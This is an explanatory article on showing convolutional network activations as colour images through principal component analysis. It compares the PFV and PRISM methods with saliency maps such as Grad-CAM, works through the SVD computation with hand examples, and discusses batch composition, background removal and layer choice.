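# Showing several learned features in one image: principal components of convolutional network activations as colours

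## Activations, principal components and the three-colour image

A convolutional neural network learns from example images to sort pictures into categories or do a related task. In the process, it computes hundreds of numbers to describe each region of a picture, too many for a person to read. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for replacing long lists of numbers with short ones, can reduce these to three, which a screen can display as amounts of red, green and blue. Regions that the network describes similarly then have similar colours. In *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bakken, Kvam and colleagues (2020) ran six photographs of dogs and cats through VGG16, a well-known image classifier. Their method, PFV, produced different colours for the dogs, the cats and the background without being given any labels.

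VGG16 had already learned from the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, 120 of them dog breeds. This training very likely makes the network's activations differ between dogs and cats, and PFV shows the difference without using labels itself.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer is a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, learned during training, that the network applies at one position after another in its input. At each position, the network multiplies the input numbers by the weights and adds the products. Most networks then set negative sums to zero. The result is called an activation. It is large where the input matches the filter's pattern and small or zero elsewhere.

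The network applies the same filter everywhere, so one filter produces a grid of activations. A filter in this role is usually called a channel, and a layer may have several hundred. All the activations of one layer for one image make up its feature map, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an illustrated online article, describes as a cube with two axes for the place in the image and a third for the channel. A slice across the cube shows where a single channel is active. A column through it, at one cell of the grid, holds the activations of all channels at that place. Here, "position" means a cell together with its column.

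For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces a 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels. Each of the 196 positions in the grid has a column of 512 numbers, so a batch of six pictures analysed together gives 1,176 columns. Each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its activations depend on a much larger area around that square.

Some individual channels respond to recognisable things. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) notes that units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and units in late layers to objects and body parts. But a feature, meaning a pattern that the network has learned to respond to, may consist of moderate activity in fifty of the 512 channels, each of which also takes part in other features. This can happen because training rewards only the right final answer,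 and a later layer can use a combination of channels as easily as a single one. Picking three interesting channels and displaying them may therefore miss such features. How much features are spread across channels varies between networks. GoogLeNet, another classifier, has unusually many channels that match something a person can name, and the reason is not clear.

*Learning to See Analogies* (2020), which calls such spread-out patterns distributed representations, describes a simple way to inspect them in a very small network. If a layer has fewer than four units, one can give each unit an axis of a graph, plot every input as a point and look for clusters. A layer with 512 channels has too many dimensions to plot this way, so the next best option is a good three-dimensional approximation.

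### Principal component analysis

The approximation starts from the same geometric picture. Each position is a point, and its 512 activations are its coordinates in a space with one axis per channel. The 1,176 positions of the dog-and-cat batch form a cloud in that space. The cloud is not round: channels that respond to the same things rise and fall together, so it is long in some directions and thin in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which it is longest:

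$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\bigl(v\cdot(x_p-\bar{x})\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_p$ is the list of activations at position $p$, $\bar{x}$ is the average list over all $N$ positions, and $v$ is a candidate direction of length one. The quantity to maximise is the variance of the points along $v$, and the direction that maximises it is the first principal component. The second component maximises the variance among directions at right angles to the first, and the third does so among directions at right angles to both. With a component in place of $v$, the expression inside the large brackets is the position's score, which is how far its activations lie from the average along that component. The three scores at each position set its red, green and blue values in the colour image.

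Suppose a layer had two channels and the batch had only four positions, with activations (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4). The average is (3, 3). The points spread most along the diagonal on which both channels rise together, so this diagonal is the first component, and the four scores on it are about 2.8, −2.8, 0 and 0. The second component is the other diagonal, on which one channel rises as the other falls, with scores of about 0, 0, 1.4 and −1.4. Neither component coincides with a single channel, which is why components are useful when features spread over many channels. The activations here are never negative, but a score can be, which means that the position lies on the other side of the average along that component.

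The squared scores in this example add up to 16 on the first component and 4 on the second, so the first accounts for 80% of the variation and the second for 20%. This share is called the component's explained variance. Adding the shares of three components gives a rough idea of how much a picture made from them leaves out. For some kinds of data, they leave out almost nothing. In *Principal-Components-Based Display Strategy for Spectral Imagery*, Tyo, Konsolakis and colleagues (2003) analysed an aerial image of a mining district in Nevada with 50 infrared bands per pixel, and three components explained over 99.3% of the variance.

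A neural network's activations cannot usually be reduced to three components with so little loss. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that the features of DINO, a family of image networks, have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few components carry most of the variance and the rest is spread over many more. In *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), which studies image features for self-driving cars, it took about 14 components to reach 90% of the variance even among the 128 strongest regions. Three colours therefore show less than 90% of the variance in those features, and two regions with the same colour may still differ along the fourth or a later component.

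High variance also doesn't necessarily make a component important, because the formula doesn't use the categories or the network's answer. Early components capture patterns that vary strongly over many positions, and a large area of grass against sky can produce such a pattern as well as an animal can. Tyo and colleagues warn that in aerial images, a material present in only a few pixels may contribute too little variance to appear in the first few components. The same could happen to a small object in a photograph.

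Principal components must be at right angles to one another. Bakken and colleagues value this requirement because it stops any component from repeating what another has already explained, which builds contrast into the picture. But a network's features need not be at right angles, and other decompositions, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, drop the requirement.

### The difference from saliency maps

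By 2020 there were already many ways to visualise the inside of a classifier. Most produced a saliency map, which is a heat map of the image regions that matter most for one chosen output of the network. Bakken and colleagues used two of these methods as a comparison.

The better known method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The user runs the image forward through the network and picks a class, say "tiger cat". A backward pass, which calculates from the output towards the input, then finds how much the score of that class would change with each activation in the last convolutional layer. Averaging these sensitivities over all positions gives one weight per channel. Grad-CAM adds up the channels with those weights and sets negative sums to zero. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for VGG16, which the user enlarges to fit the image. In a photograph of a cat and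 a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but not the dog, and the map for "boxer" does the opposite.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation, from Zhang and colleagues, also begins with a chosen output. It puts all the probability on that output and passes it down layer by layer, giving larger shares to units with high activations and strong positive connections to the unit above. For an image with an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" still highlights the zebra. The contrastive version therefore builds an artificial "not elephant" output with all the weights reversed and subtracts its map from the first, which cancels what the two maps have in common and makes the elephant stand out. In practice, Zhang and colleagues do this subtraction one layer below the output and send only the difference further down, so the contrastive map takes a single backward pass.

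Grad-CAM and PCA work similarly, although their images look different. Both reduce the activations at each position in the last feature map to a weighted sum over channels. Grad-CAM computes the weights from the gradients of a chosen class's score. Because PCA depends only on how the activations vary, it needs no chosen class or backward pass, just a single forward pass of the whole batch.

Bakken and colleagues compared the three methods on a batch of three photographs, again with VGG16. For the two saliency methods they had to choose classes, and they took the three most probable for each photograph, which gave nine heat maps per method. For one photograph these were lynx (probability 0.70), tiger cat (0.16) and tabby (0.06), so all three maps concerned kinds of cat. PFV produced one colour image per photograph, and the colours had the same meaning in all three images. Bakken and colleagues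 compared the results only by eye, without a score or a test with viewers, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well their maps located objects and ran studies with people.

The saving in computation is small for two or three classes, because Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, but it grows with the number of classes. The stronger argument for using principal components is that a user of saliency maps has to know which classes to ask about, and the maps will never highlight a region that has no bearing on any of those classes.

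*PRISM* (Szandała and Maciejewski, 2022), which presents a closely related method, gives a second argument. It examines how VGG16 tells timber wolves from coyotes. Grad-CAM highlighted the body and the head in both species. A sharper variant of Grad-CAM showed more detail, but a viewer still could not tell which detail made the difference, because each map shows support for its own class and the two maps share no common scale of features. In a colour image of both animals together, a part that the network represents differently in the wolf and the coyote can take a different colour in each.

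Bakken and colleagues acknowledge that the colours have "no direct connection to the final classification". Szandała and Maciejewski call the lack of a saliency indicator the biggest setback of their method. In their example, a photograph of a dog beside a mushroom, the colour image marks both as if they mattered equally, although the classes that the network proposes are all canine. A saliency map for the top class is the right tool for finding the evidence for that class, whereas the colour image shows which distinctions the layer makes in the first place.

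### Where the picture comes from

Researchers showed three principal components as three colours long before they applied the method to neural networks. In 2003, Tyo and colleagues described it as "a common method" for aerial images with many spectral bands. Liu, Yuen and colleagues (2008), in *SIFT flow*, applied it to SIFT descriptors, which summarise the local structure around a pixel in 128 numbers using a hand-designed procedure. They used the colours only for display and matched images using all 128 numbers.

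Learned features followed in the next decade. In *PCA-Initialized Deep Neural Networks Applied To Document Image Analysis*, Seuret, Alberti and colleagues (2017) applied an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, to scanned historical manuscripts. They centred the network on each pixel of a page in turn and stored its first three activations as red, green and blue. Without labels, the main part of a decoration came out green, the thin red lines beneath it purple, and the lines of text yellowish. They used PCA to set the network's starting weights, and the colours showed activations directly rather than principal components.

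The full method, with PCA applied to the output of a convolutional network, appeared a year later. Vondrick, Shrivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Emerges by Colorizing Videos*, trained a network to colour grey videos by copying colours from an earlier frame, which led it to describe each place in a frame by 64 numbers. They reduced these to three with PCA and plotted them as colours. *Multigrid Predictive Filter Flow for Unsupervised Learning on Videos* (2019) did the same with another video network, but the colours largely reproduced those of the original frames. According to the paper, this happened because the training task rewarded matching pixel colours and never required any understanding of objects.

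So PFV was not the first method to produce this kind of image. Bakken and colleagues believed it was the first to project this kind of information back onto the image in one pass, but the earlier video work makes that claim hard to defend in any broad sense. They added activation weighting, which uses earlier layers to sharpen the image and dim weak regions. They also argued that the image is a practical tool for finding the causes of errors and judging whether a network will suit new data. PRISM came out the year after as a software package, in Szandała (2021), *TorchPRISM*, and then in the 2022 paper with the wolves and coyotes. Its central computation is nearly the same as PFV's, but neither PRISM paper cites PFV.

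Since then, the three-colour image has become a routine illustration for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each. *DINOv3* (2025) uses it to compare four such networks on the same photographs, and *CanViT* (2026) takes the approach from *DINOv3*. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) credits two other transformer papers, one of them on DINOv3's predecessor. The practice seems to have spread through this line of work, and the images are usually made without PFV's activation weighting.

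## Computing the colour image step by step

PFV first reduces a late layer of the network to three component scores per position, which set the colours of the image. It then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and adds detail by multiplying it by a map of how active the earlier layers are. PRISM computes the scores in the same way but enlarges and multiplies them differently. The sizes below are for a batch of six photographs of 224 by 224 pixels passed through VGG16.

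### Collecting the feature maps

VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. Each block ends with a max-pooling step, which halves the height and width of the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each two-by-two square of cells. Bakken and colleagues save the feature map just before each max-pooling step, so one forward pass per photograph gives them five feature maps.

| Feature map | Grid | Channels | Pixels per cell | Use in PFV |
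|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 × 1 | weighting |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 2 × 2 | weighting |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 × 4 | weighting |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 × 8 | weighting |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 × 16 | decomposition into components |

Recording a layer's output requires no changes to the network. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, a program can attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the layer produces its output and can store a copy of it. The PRISM package by Szandała attaches all the hooks with one command. The user then runs the photographs through the network, ignores the predicted classes and requests the colour images with another command.

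### From feature map to matrix

PyTorch stores the fifth feature map of the whole batch as a block of numbers with four axes: image, channel, height and width, here 6 × 512 × 14 × 14. PCA needs a table, or matrix, so the program gives each position in each image its own row and each channel its own column, which makes 1,176 rows and 512 columns.

The matrix does not record which positions are neighbours, or even which rows come from the same photograph, so shuffling the rows would give the same components. If a whole dog comes out in one colour before any smoothing, this is because the activations are similar across the dog.

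Flattening is easy to get wrong. The PFV and PRISM papers describe it simply as reshaping, but PyTorch's reshape command keeps the numbers in their stored order, in which all the positions of one channel come before those of the next. Reshaping directly would fill the first row of 512 with the values of the first two channels at all 196 positions of the first photograph, followed by 120 numbers from the third channel. The colours would be meaningless, but the program would report no error because the total count is right. The example code in Lightly's *Visualizing ViT Patch Features with PCA*, a software company's guide to making such images from vision transformers, avoids this by moving the channel axis to the end before flattening.

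The next step is to subtract each column's mean, which gives the centred matrix $X$. PCA requires a separate mean for each channel, although neither Bakken and colleagues nor Szandała specifies this. Subtracting one overall mean from the entire matrix would leave channels with higher or lower averages uncentred, and the first component could then point towards the average position instead of along the direction in which positions differ most.

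### Singular value decomposition

Both methods find the components by singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a product of three:

$$X=USV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components. Each is a vector of 512 numbers, one per channel, with length one and at right angles to all the others. The diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge 0$, and its other entries are zero. $U$ has one row for each of the 1,176 positions, and its columns also have length one.

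We can see why the columns of $V$ are the components by computing the variance of the positions along any direction $v$ of length one. This variance is $v^{\top}X^{\top}Xv/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of positions. Substituting the decomposition gives $X^{\top}X=VS^{2}V^{\top}$, because the columns of $U$ are at right angles and have length one. The variance along component $i$ is therefore $s_i^2/(N-1)$. Since $s_1$ is the largest singular value, no direction has a larger variance than the first column of $V$.

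The explained variance of component $i$ follows directly:

$$\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

*CNN Filter DB* (2022) uses the same formula to study the weights of trained filters, with nine weights per filter instead of 512 activations per position. *PCA II*, the notes for the data science course Data 100, recommends plotting the squared singular values from largest to smallest and looking for the point where they drop off. Szandała and Maciejewski's software plots the variance across all components along with the colour images.

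The scores come from multiplying both sides of the decomposition by $V$:

$$XV=US$$

The left side defines a score, and the right side gives the same numbers from the other two matrices. Bakken and colleagues and Szandała compute $US$ and keep its first three columns, a matrix $D$ of 1,176 rows and 3 columns. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), which treats the components of a network's activations as its features, uses the left side instead, multiplying by the leading columns of $V$. This method needs only the leading components, which makes it convenient in practice. Lightly's code estimates three of them with a faster approximate routine, without computing the other 509.

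The original papers use the term "principal component" for different parts of the decomposition. Bakken and colleagues use it for the columns of $US$, which are scores, and *CNN Filter DB* uses it for the columns of $V$. *Visualizing key features in X-ray images of epoxy resins* (2020), which applies SVD to a small network trained on X-ray pictures, uses it for the columns of $U$. Here, a component is always a column of $V$.

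### An example with four positions

The whole calculation can be done by hand for a single image with a two-by-two grid of positions and a layer of three channels. Suppose the activations at the four positions are (8, 6, 2), (6, 8, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The channel means are then 4, 4 and 1.

After we subtract the channel means, the first two channels are both positive at positions 1 and 2 and both negative at positions 3 and 4. This shared variation is the largest pattern in the data, so the first component is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The second component, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, measures how much the first channel exceeds the second. The third channel varies independently of the other two, so it forms its own component, $(0,0,1)$.

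The singular values are $6\sqrt2$, $2\sqrt2$ and 2. Their squares are 72, 8 and 4, which add up to 84, so the components explain 85.7%, 9.5% and 4.8% of the variance. The first score of position 1 is the dot product of its centred activations (4, 2, 1) with the first component, which is $(4+2)/\sqrt2=3\sqrt2$, or about 4.24. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Position | Activations | Centred | Scores | Colour |
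|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6, 2) | (4, 2, 1) | (3√2, √2, 1) | white |
| 2 | (6, 8, 0) | (2, 4, −1) | (3√2, −√2, −1) | red |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, −4, −1) | (−3√2, √2, −1) | green |
| 4 | (0, 2, 2) | (−4, −2, 1) | (−3√2, −√2, 1) | blue |

A screen needs values between 0 and 1, so the last column shows each component's scores rescaled separately, with the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1. Position 1 has the highest score on all three components, so it gets full red, green and blue, which make white. Position 2 has the highest score only on the first component, so it is red.

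Positions 1 and 2 appear white and red, although they have the same score on the component that explains 85.7% of the variance. Their colours differ only because of the two smaller components. Stretching each component separately enlarged these two to the full range, whereas one common scale for all three would have kept them small.

### Why each position needs its own row

Bakken and colleagues describe the matrix the other way round, with channels as rows and positions as columns, so for this batch it would measure 512 by 1,176. Their next steps do not work with that layout, because $U$ and $US$ would then have one row per channel. The first three columns of $US$ would hold 512 × 3 = 1,536 numbers, but six colour images of 14 by 14 cells need 1,176 × 3 = 3,528.

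In the four-position example, the first three columns of $US$ would be (6, 6, 0), (2, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are the three components multiplied by their singular values. They describe how the channels vary together but contain no information about position in the image. With channels as rows, the scores are in $VS$ instead, so one can either use $VS$ or transpose the matrix before decomposing it.

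Both PRISM papers put positions in rows and channels in columns, and with this layout $US$ gives the scores. *Visualizing key features in X-ray images of epoxy resins* uses the same layout, with the feature map of one channel in each of its 128 columns. The problem in the PFV paper is probably only a notation error, because its published images show recognisable dogs and cats in the right places, which a matrix with one row per channel could not have produced.

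### Enlarging and weighting in PFV

The program now puts the 1,176 rows of scores back in their places, which gives six grids of 14 by 14 cells, with three numbers in each cell. If it displayed these grids directly, each cell would appear as a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Szandała and Maciejewski show this raw output for a coyote and a timber wolf and describe it as checkered.

PFV enlarges the grids to 224 by 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the scores in the four nearest cells. The blocks disappear, but the interpolation adds no information about what lies inside a cell. A border between two regions becomes a gradual transition about 16 pixels wide.

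The activation weighting comes next. For photograph $b$, PFV adds up all the channels of each earlier feature map $F_l$ at every position. It enlarges the four resulting maps to the size of the photograph, adds them together and multiplies the enlarged scores $D^b$ by the total:

$$A^b=\sum_{l=1}^{4}\mathrm{up}\Bigl(\sum_{c}F_l(b,c)\Bigr)$$

$$I^b=\mathrm{normalise}\bigl(A^b\circ\mathrm{up}(D^b)\bigr)$$

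Here "up" stands for the interpolation and $\circ$ for pixelwise multiplication. All three scores at a pixel get the same weight, which changes their size but keeps their proportions. VGG16 sets negative sums to zero in each layer, so the weights cannot be negative and a score never changes sign. A weight of zero would set all three scores to zero, the same scores that a position with exactly average activations would have.

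Bakken and colleagues show their dog and cat photographs with and without weighting. The unweighted version has more colour in the background. They conclude that weighting strengthens the strongest features.

PFV adds the four maps without first bringing them to a common scale. The fourth feature map sums 512 channels and the first sums 64, so the fourth will count for more unless its activations are much weaker. The weighting could therefore be fairly coarse in one network and fine in another. The PFV paper also does not define "normalise", the step that decides which score becomes which brightness, so anyone who programs the method from the paper has to choose a rule.

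### Gradual extrapolation in PRISM

PRISM goes back to the size of the photograph in several steps. It uses a procedure called gradual extrapolation, which Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, first proposed for sharpening saliency maps. The procedure enlarges a map only to the size of the preceding feature map, multiplies it by the average activation there and repeats this until it reaches the original size. In VGG16, the grid grows from 14 to 28, 56, 112 and finally 224 cells across. With $m_l$ as the average over the channels of feature map $l$, each step is

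$$D_l=\mathrm{up}(D_{l+1})\circ\frac{m_l}{\max m_l}$$

where "up" now enlarges only to the next grid. Dividing by the largest average keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

The formula in Szandała's *TorchPRISM* paper multiplies by the sum of the channels and omits this division. For a single photograph, the two versions differ at each step only by a constant factor. That factor matters because PRISM later cuts off values below −1 or above 1 and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Szandała does this so that the colours are easier to tell apart.

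The effect of clipping depends on how large the values are. In the four-position example, every score has a magnitude of at least 1, so clipping the unweighted scores gives the same white, red, green and blue as stretching did. Clipping also makes scores of 1.2 and 12 identical. If most values lie far outside the limits, as they probably would after multiplying by several undivided sums over hundreds of channels, the image contains mostly eight colours, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. With small weights, the values stay near zero and the region fades to grey.

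The bigger difference between the methods is that PFV adds the maps of the earlier layers, whereas PRISM multiplies by them one after another. Suppose four maps, each scaled to between 0 and 1, have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 at one pixel and 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 at another. The sums are 3.5 and 2.7, so addition gives the first pixel about 1.3 times the weight of the second. The products are about 0.58 and 0.065, so multiplication gives it about nine times the weight. In PRISM, low activity in one layer is enough to remove most of the colour at a pixel, while in PFV the other layers can make up for it.

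Szandała tested gradual extrapolation on saliency maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that VGG16 classified with full confidence. The test removes the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. A faster fall means that the map has better identified what the network relies on. Gradual extrapolation improved Grad-CAM noticeably and contrastive excitation backpropagation slightly, and it added less than 10% to the computing time. These results support its use on heat maps for a single class. Neither PRISM paper repeats the test with colour images, which would be hard to do because the colours don't rank pixels by importance.

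It is also unclear how well the procedure works in other networks. Szandała used it to sharpen saliency maps in five networks, three of them outside the VGG family. But Szandała and Maciejewski warn in the instructions for the PRISM software that it may not behave properly outside that family. One possible reason is that the procedure takes a step at each max-pooling layer. VGG16 has five, spread evenly through the network, but ResNet-50, which Szandała also tested, has only one and shrinks its grid mostly by other means.

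### The procedure as pseudocode

The two methods share everything up to the grid of scores. The PRISM part below includes the division from gradual extrapolation.

```
# Shared by PFV and PRISM
maps = feature maps before each max-pooling step, from one forward pass
F = last of maps                          # 6 x 512 x 14 x 14
X = move channels of F to the last axis, then flatten

# 1176 x 512
X = X - mean of each column
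U, S, V = svd(X)
D = first 3 columns of U * S              # 1176 x 3
D = put rows of D back in their places    # 6 x 14 x 14 x 3

# PFV
A = 0
for M in the four earlier maps:
    A = A + enlarge(sum of M over channels, 224 x 224)
image = normalise(A * enlarge(D, 224 x 224))

# PRISM
for M in the four earlier maps, deepest first:
    W = mean of M over channels
    D = enlarge(D, grid of M) * W / (largest W in each photograph)
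image = (clip(D, -1, 1) + 1) / 2
```

The last line maps −1 to 0, zero to a medium value and 1 to full brightness.

### Where the fine outlines come from

A finished colour image may trace the edge of a dog's ear to within a pixel or two, although the decomposed layer, which supplies the colours, has only one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels. The sharp outline comes from weighting each pixel's scores by the activity of earlier layers. Interpolation gives two neighbouring pixels, one on the ear and one just outside it, almost the same first score, say 4.0 and 3.9. If the earlier layers are ten times as active on the ear, with weights of 30 and 3, the products are 120 and 11.7, so the colour drops sharply at the ear's edge.

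Most of the finest detail must come from the first feature map, the only one with a cell for every pixel. This map is the output of the second of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, and units that early in the network respond mainly to edges and colours. They would respond to the edge of a shadow or a painted line as readily as to the edge of an ear, so a sharp outline is not evidence that the network has recognised the object inside it.

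This weakens one of the arguments for PFV. Bakken and colleagues criticise several gradient-based methods for relying too much on the input image, and they wanted a method that depends on the network's activations rather than on edges in the picture. PFV uses only activations, but in the first layers these largely follow the edges, so the weighting brings back part of the dependence PFV was meant to avoid.

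Weighting can also change which part of an object stands out. In one of Szandała's photographs of a wolf, plain Grad-CAM highlighted the body, but after gradual extrapolation the strongest region was around the head. Szandała notes that this agrees with excitation backpropagation, which mainly highlighted the heads with or without sharpening. This supports the new result somewhat, but the head may also stand out simply because its eyes and dark markings give it more edges than the flank. Szandała also acknowledges that the procedure cannot correct a saliency map that highlights entirely the wrong place.

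For this reason it is worth making the image without weighting as well. PRISM has a setting that turns gradual extrapolation off, and in PFV one can omit the multiplication by $A^b$. The unweighted image is blurred or blocky, but all its differences in colour come from the decomposed layer. A border between two colours that is visible only in the weighted image therefore comes from the earlier layers.

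## Choosing the images, the layer and the colour scaling

The same network and photograph can give very different colour images, depending on the other images in the batch, the treatment of the background, the layer that supplies the activations and the rule that turns scores into brightness. No setting suits every purpose, but the image usually shows visible signs of a bad one.

### The images in the batch

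Principal components describe how the positions in a batch differ from one another, so they change when the batch changes. Bakken and colleagues showed this by running PFV on single photographs. The colours then separated parts of the animal, such as the ears and the nose, instead of dogs, cats and background. A photograph with two objects still showed some contrast between the classes.

A short calculation explains the change. Suppose the positions fall into two groups, say dog and cat, whose average activations lie a distance $d$ apart, and a fraction $q$ of the positions belongs to the first group. Along the line that joins the two averages, the difference between the groups contributes this much variance:

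$$q(1-q)\,d^2$$

With equal groups this is $0.25d^2$. If only one position in twenty shows a cat, it falls to $0.0475d^2$, less than a fifth as much. Variation among the dogs may well exceed that. With no cats it is zero, and the components can only describe differences within dogs and their surroundings.

A user can therefore choose the contrast by choosing the images in the batch. Including similar amounts of two classes helps show how a layer distinguishes them, while including only one class helps show its parts. Each position has its own row in the matrix, so what matters is the area a class covers, not the number of photographs. One close-up of a dog can outweigh several photographs of distant cats.

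*DINO-Tok* found a similar effect within a single photograph. It applied PCA to the DINO features of four crops and recorded which of the 768 channels ranked first. Channel 755 ranked first in the two crops that kept a ruler and enough of its surroundings, channel 616 in a crop dominated by an eye, and channel 219 in a close-up of a finger. Channel 755 also ranked first in 1,298 of 1,300 ImageNet photographs of rulers, so the ranking can be very stable while the subject stays the same. However, four crops of one photograph are only an illustration, and the paper reports the count only for rulers, so channel 755 may also rank first for many other subjects.

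A batch can also contain too little variety. *From Phase to Phenomenon* (2026) trained a network to describe how light scatters beneath the surface of materials. On a piece of soap made of several materials, the PCA colours marked the veins. On a hand shovel, where the scattering was nearly the same everywhere, the colours followed which way each part of the surface faced, because the features also depended on the local lighting. PCA always returns a first component, even if the variation it describes is uninteresting, and stretching the scores can make that component as vivid as any other.

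In an unsuitable batch, two things a user wants to compare usually have the same colour, while the colours mark some other difference. Removing the unrelated images and refitting the principal components often helps. Bakken and colleagues did this with the animals in Pascal VOC, a standard photograph collection.

### One basis for all images or one for each

To compare colours between images, a user has to fit one mean and one set of components to all of them. Separate fits can produce different components for each image. Even if the components agree, their signs may differ, because the variance along $v$ and $-v$ is the same and the software may return either. An ear could then be red in one image and lack red in the next, although the network represents both ears alike.

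A separate basis for each image is better for exploring one image, because all three colours show distinctions within it. With a shared basis, the colours may instead show differences between images and leave each animal a single flat colour.

Knobel, Zisserman and Asano's *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) fits one shared PCA basis to all frames of the video sequences being compared. The basis fits those sequences closely, but adding another sequence changes all the colours. Wagner and Harmeling's *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)* (2025) combines each image of interest with 49 others from the same dataset to make the components more stable.

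*DINO-Tok* went further and fitted one basis in advance to a large part of ImageNet, to compress features rather than display them. A user could make colour images with such a basis by storing the mean and components, subtracting the mean from the activations of any new image and multiplying by the components. The new image's colours would then stay the same whatever other images appeared beside it. However, a basis fitted to everyday photographs may suit other material badly. X-ray pictures, for example, might vary so little along its first three components that they come out almost uniform in colour.

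Equal representation also matters for a shared basis. *vividRGB* (2026) compares several treatments of the features of one photograph. It estimates a common mean and basis from balanced samples of all conditions and reuses them for every treatment. Without balancing, the mean would shift towards the condition with the most samples, which would also have the most influence on the components.

### Removing the background

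In the batch of dogs and cats, one of the three colours marked the background. Activation weighting dims such a region, but it still takes up a component. Two other methods free that component to show distinctions within the objects.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) fitted PCA twice to the patch features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Its patches correspond to positions in a convolutional layer. They first ran PCA on all patches and kept only those with a positive score on the first component, which turned out to be the patches of the main object. They then fitted a second PCA to the remaining patches of three images from the same category and showed its first three components as colours. These components corresponded to parts of the objects, and the same part had matching colours across images despite changes in pose and style. They report that the first step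 traced the object's boundary very well, but they support this only with example images.

A simpler method is to fit PCA once, discard the first component and display the next three. *Jolia* (Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) did this for networks that analyse CT scans, because the first component was "heavily linked to the background". In the images from the paper's own network, the heart, bones and liver had clearly different colours.

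The four-position example shows that these methods give different results. Its first component separates positions 1 and 2 from positions 3 and 4. The two-stage method keeps only positions 1 and 2 and fits a new component, $(1,-1,1)/\sqrt3$, which points exactly along the difference between them. Discarding the first component keeps all four positions and the old second and third components. Positions 1 and 3 then have the same score on the second component, so they look more alike than they are. Discarding the first component is easier and needs no threshold, but the background stays in the image and has influenced the remaining components.

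Both methods assume that the first component separates foreground from background. The formula for two groups implies that this is likely when the object covers a good part of the image and its activations are far from those of the background. It is less likely for a small object, which contributes little variance. The first component may then separate parts of the background, such as sky and grass.

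If the assumption is wrong, thresholding deletes part of what the user wanted to see. In a close-up of a face, the first component may separate the eyes and mouth from the skin, so half of the face disappears. In a photograph of two unlike objects, it may separate one of them from everything else, so thresholding removes the other object along with the background. Discarding the component has a less obvious effect because nothing is missing from the image. If the component separated dogs from cats, the two animals may now have the same colours, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network hardly distinguishes them.

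For this reason, displaying the first component alone as a grey image is useful before removing anything. The image also shows whether the object's scores are positive or negative. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so keeping the positive scores may keep the sky and delete the dog, in which case the user has to reverse the sign.

The threshold also matters. Zero is the average score, which lies between the two groups whatever their sizes, provided that each is compact. Wagner and Harmeling used the median instead, so half of all patches in the batch count as foreground. If objects cover only a fifth of the patches, at least three fifths of that supposed foreground must be background. Their formulas also set the rejected patches to zero but keep them in the matrix. Wagner and Harmeling needed only a mask of the objects, and they report that the second PCA made it more consistent. For a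 colour image, deleting the rejected patches' rows is safer, because a large block of zeros can form its own group and dominate the first component again.

### The layer

Decomposing an earlier layer of a convolutional network gives a finer grid of positions, but the components describe simpler patterns. In VGG16, for example, the fourth feature map has four times as many positions per photograph as the fifth.

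Depth and coarseness affect the image separately, although they increase together in VGG16. A vision transformer such as DINO keeps the same grid of patches in all its layers. *DINO-Tok* shows PCA images from shallow to deep layers of such a network, in which fine details fade with depth and regions with the same meaning become more uniform. So a finer grid would not bring back all the detail missing from a late layer, because part of it is missing from the activations themselves.

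*DINO-Tok* also measured this loss by training a decoder, a second network that rebuilds photographs from DINO's features. It scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the rebuilt pixels are closer to the original. The decoder reached 19.44 decibels from the last layer alone, and one with more than twice as many parameters reached only 19.56. With features from a shallow layer added, a decoder of the smaller size reached 25.07. The last layer evidently lacked information about colour and texture that a larger decoder could not recover.

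A late layer is the better starting point for most uses of the colour image, such as seeing which objects or parts a network distinguishes. Earlier layers are useful for questions about texture or for objects too small for the late layer's coarse grid. If the layer is too early, the colours follow light, shade and texture, so a dog's sunlit back and shaded belly differ, and the belly may match a shadow on the ground. Small objects become hard to tell from their surroundings when the layer is too late, because a bird 20 pixels wide, for example, covers little more than one cell of VGG16's last feature map.

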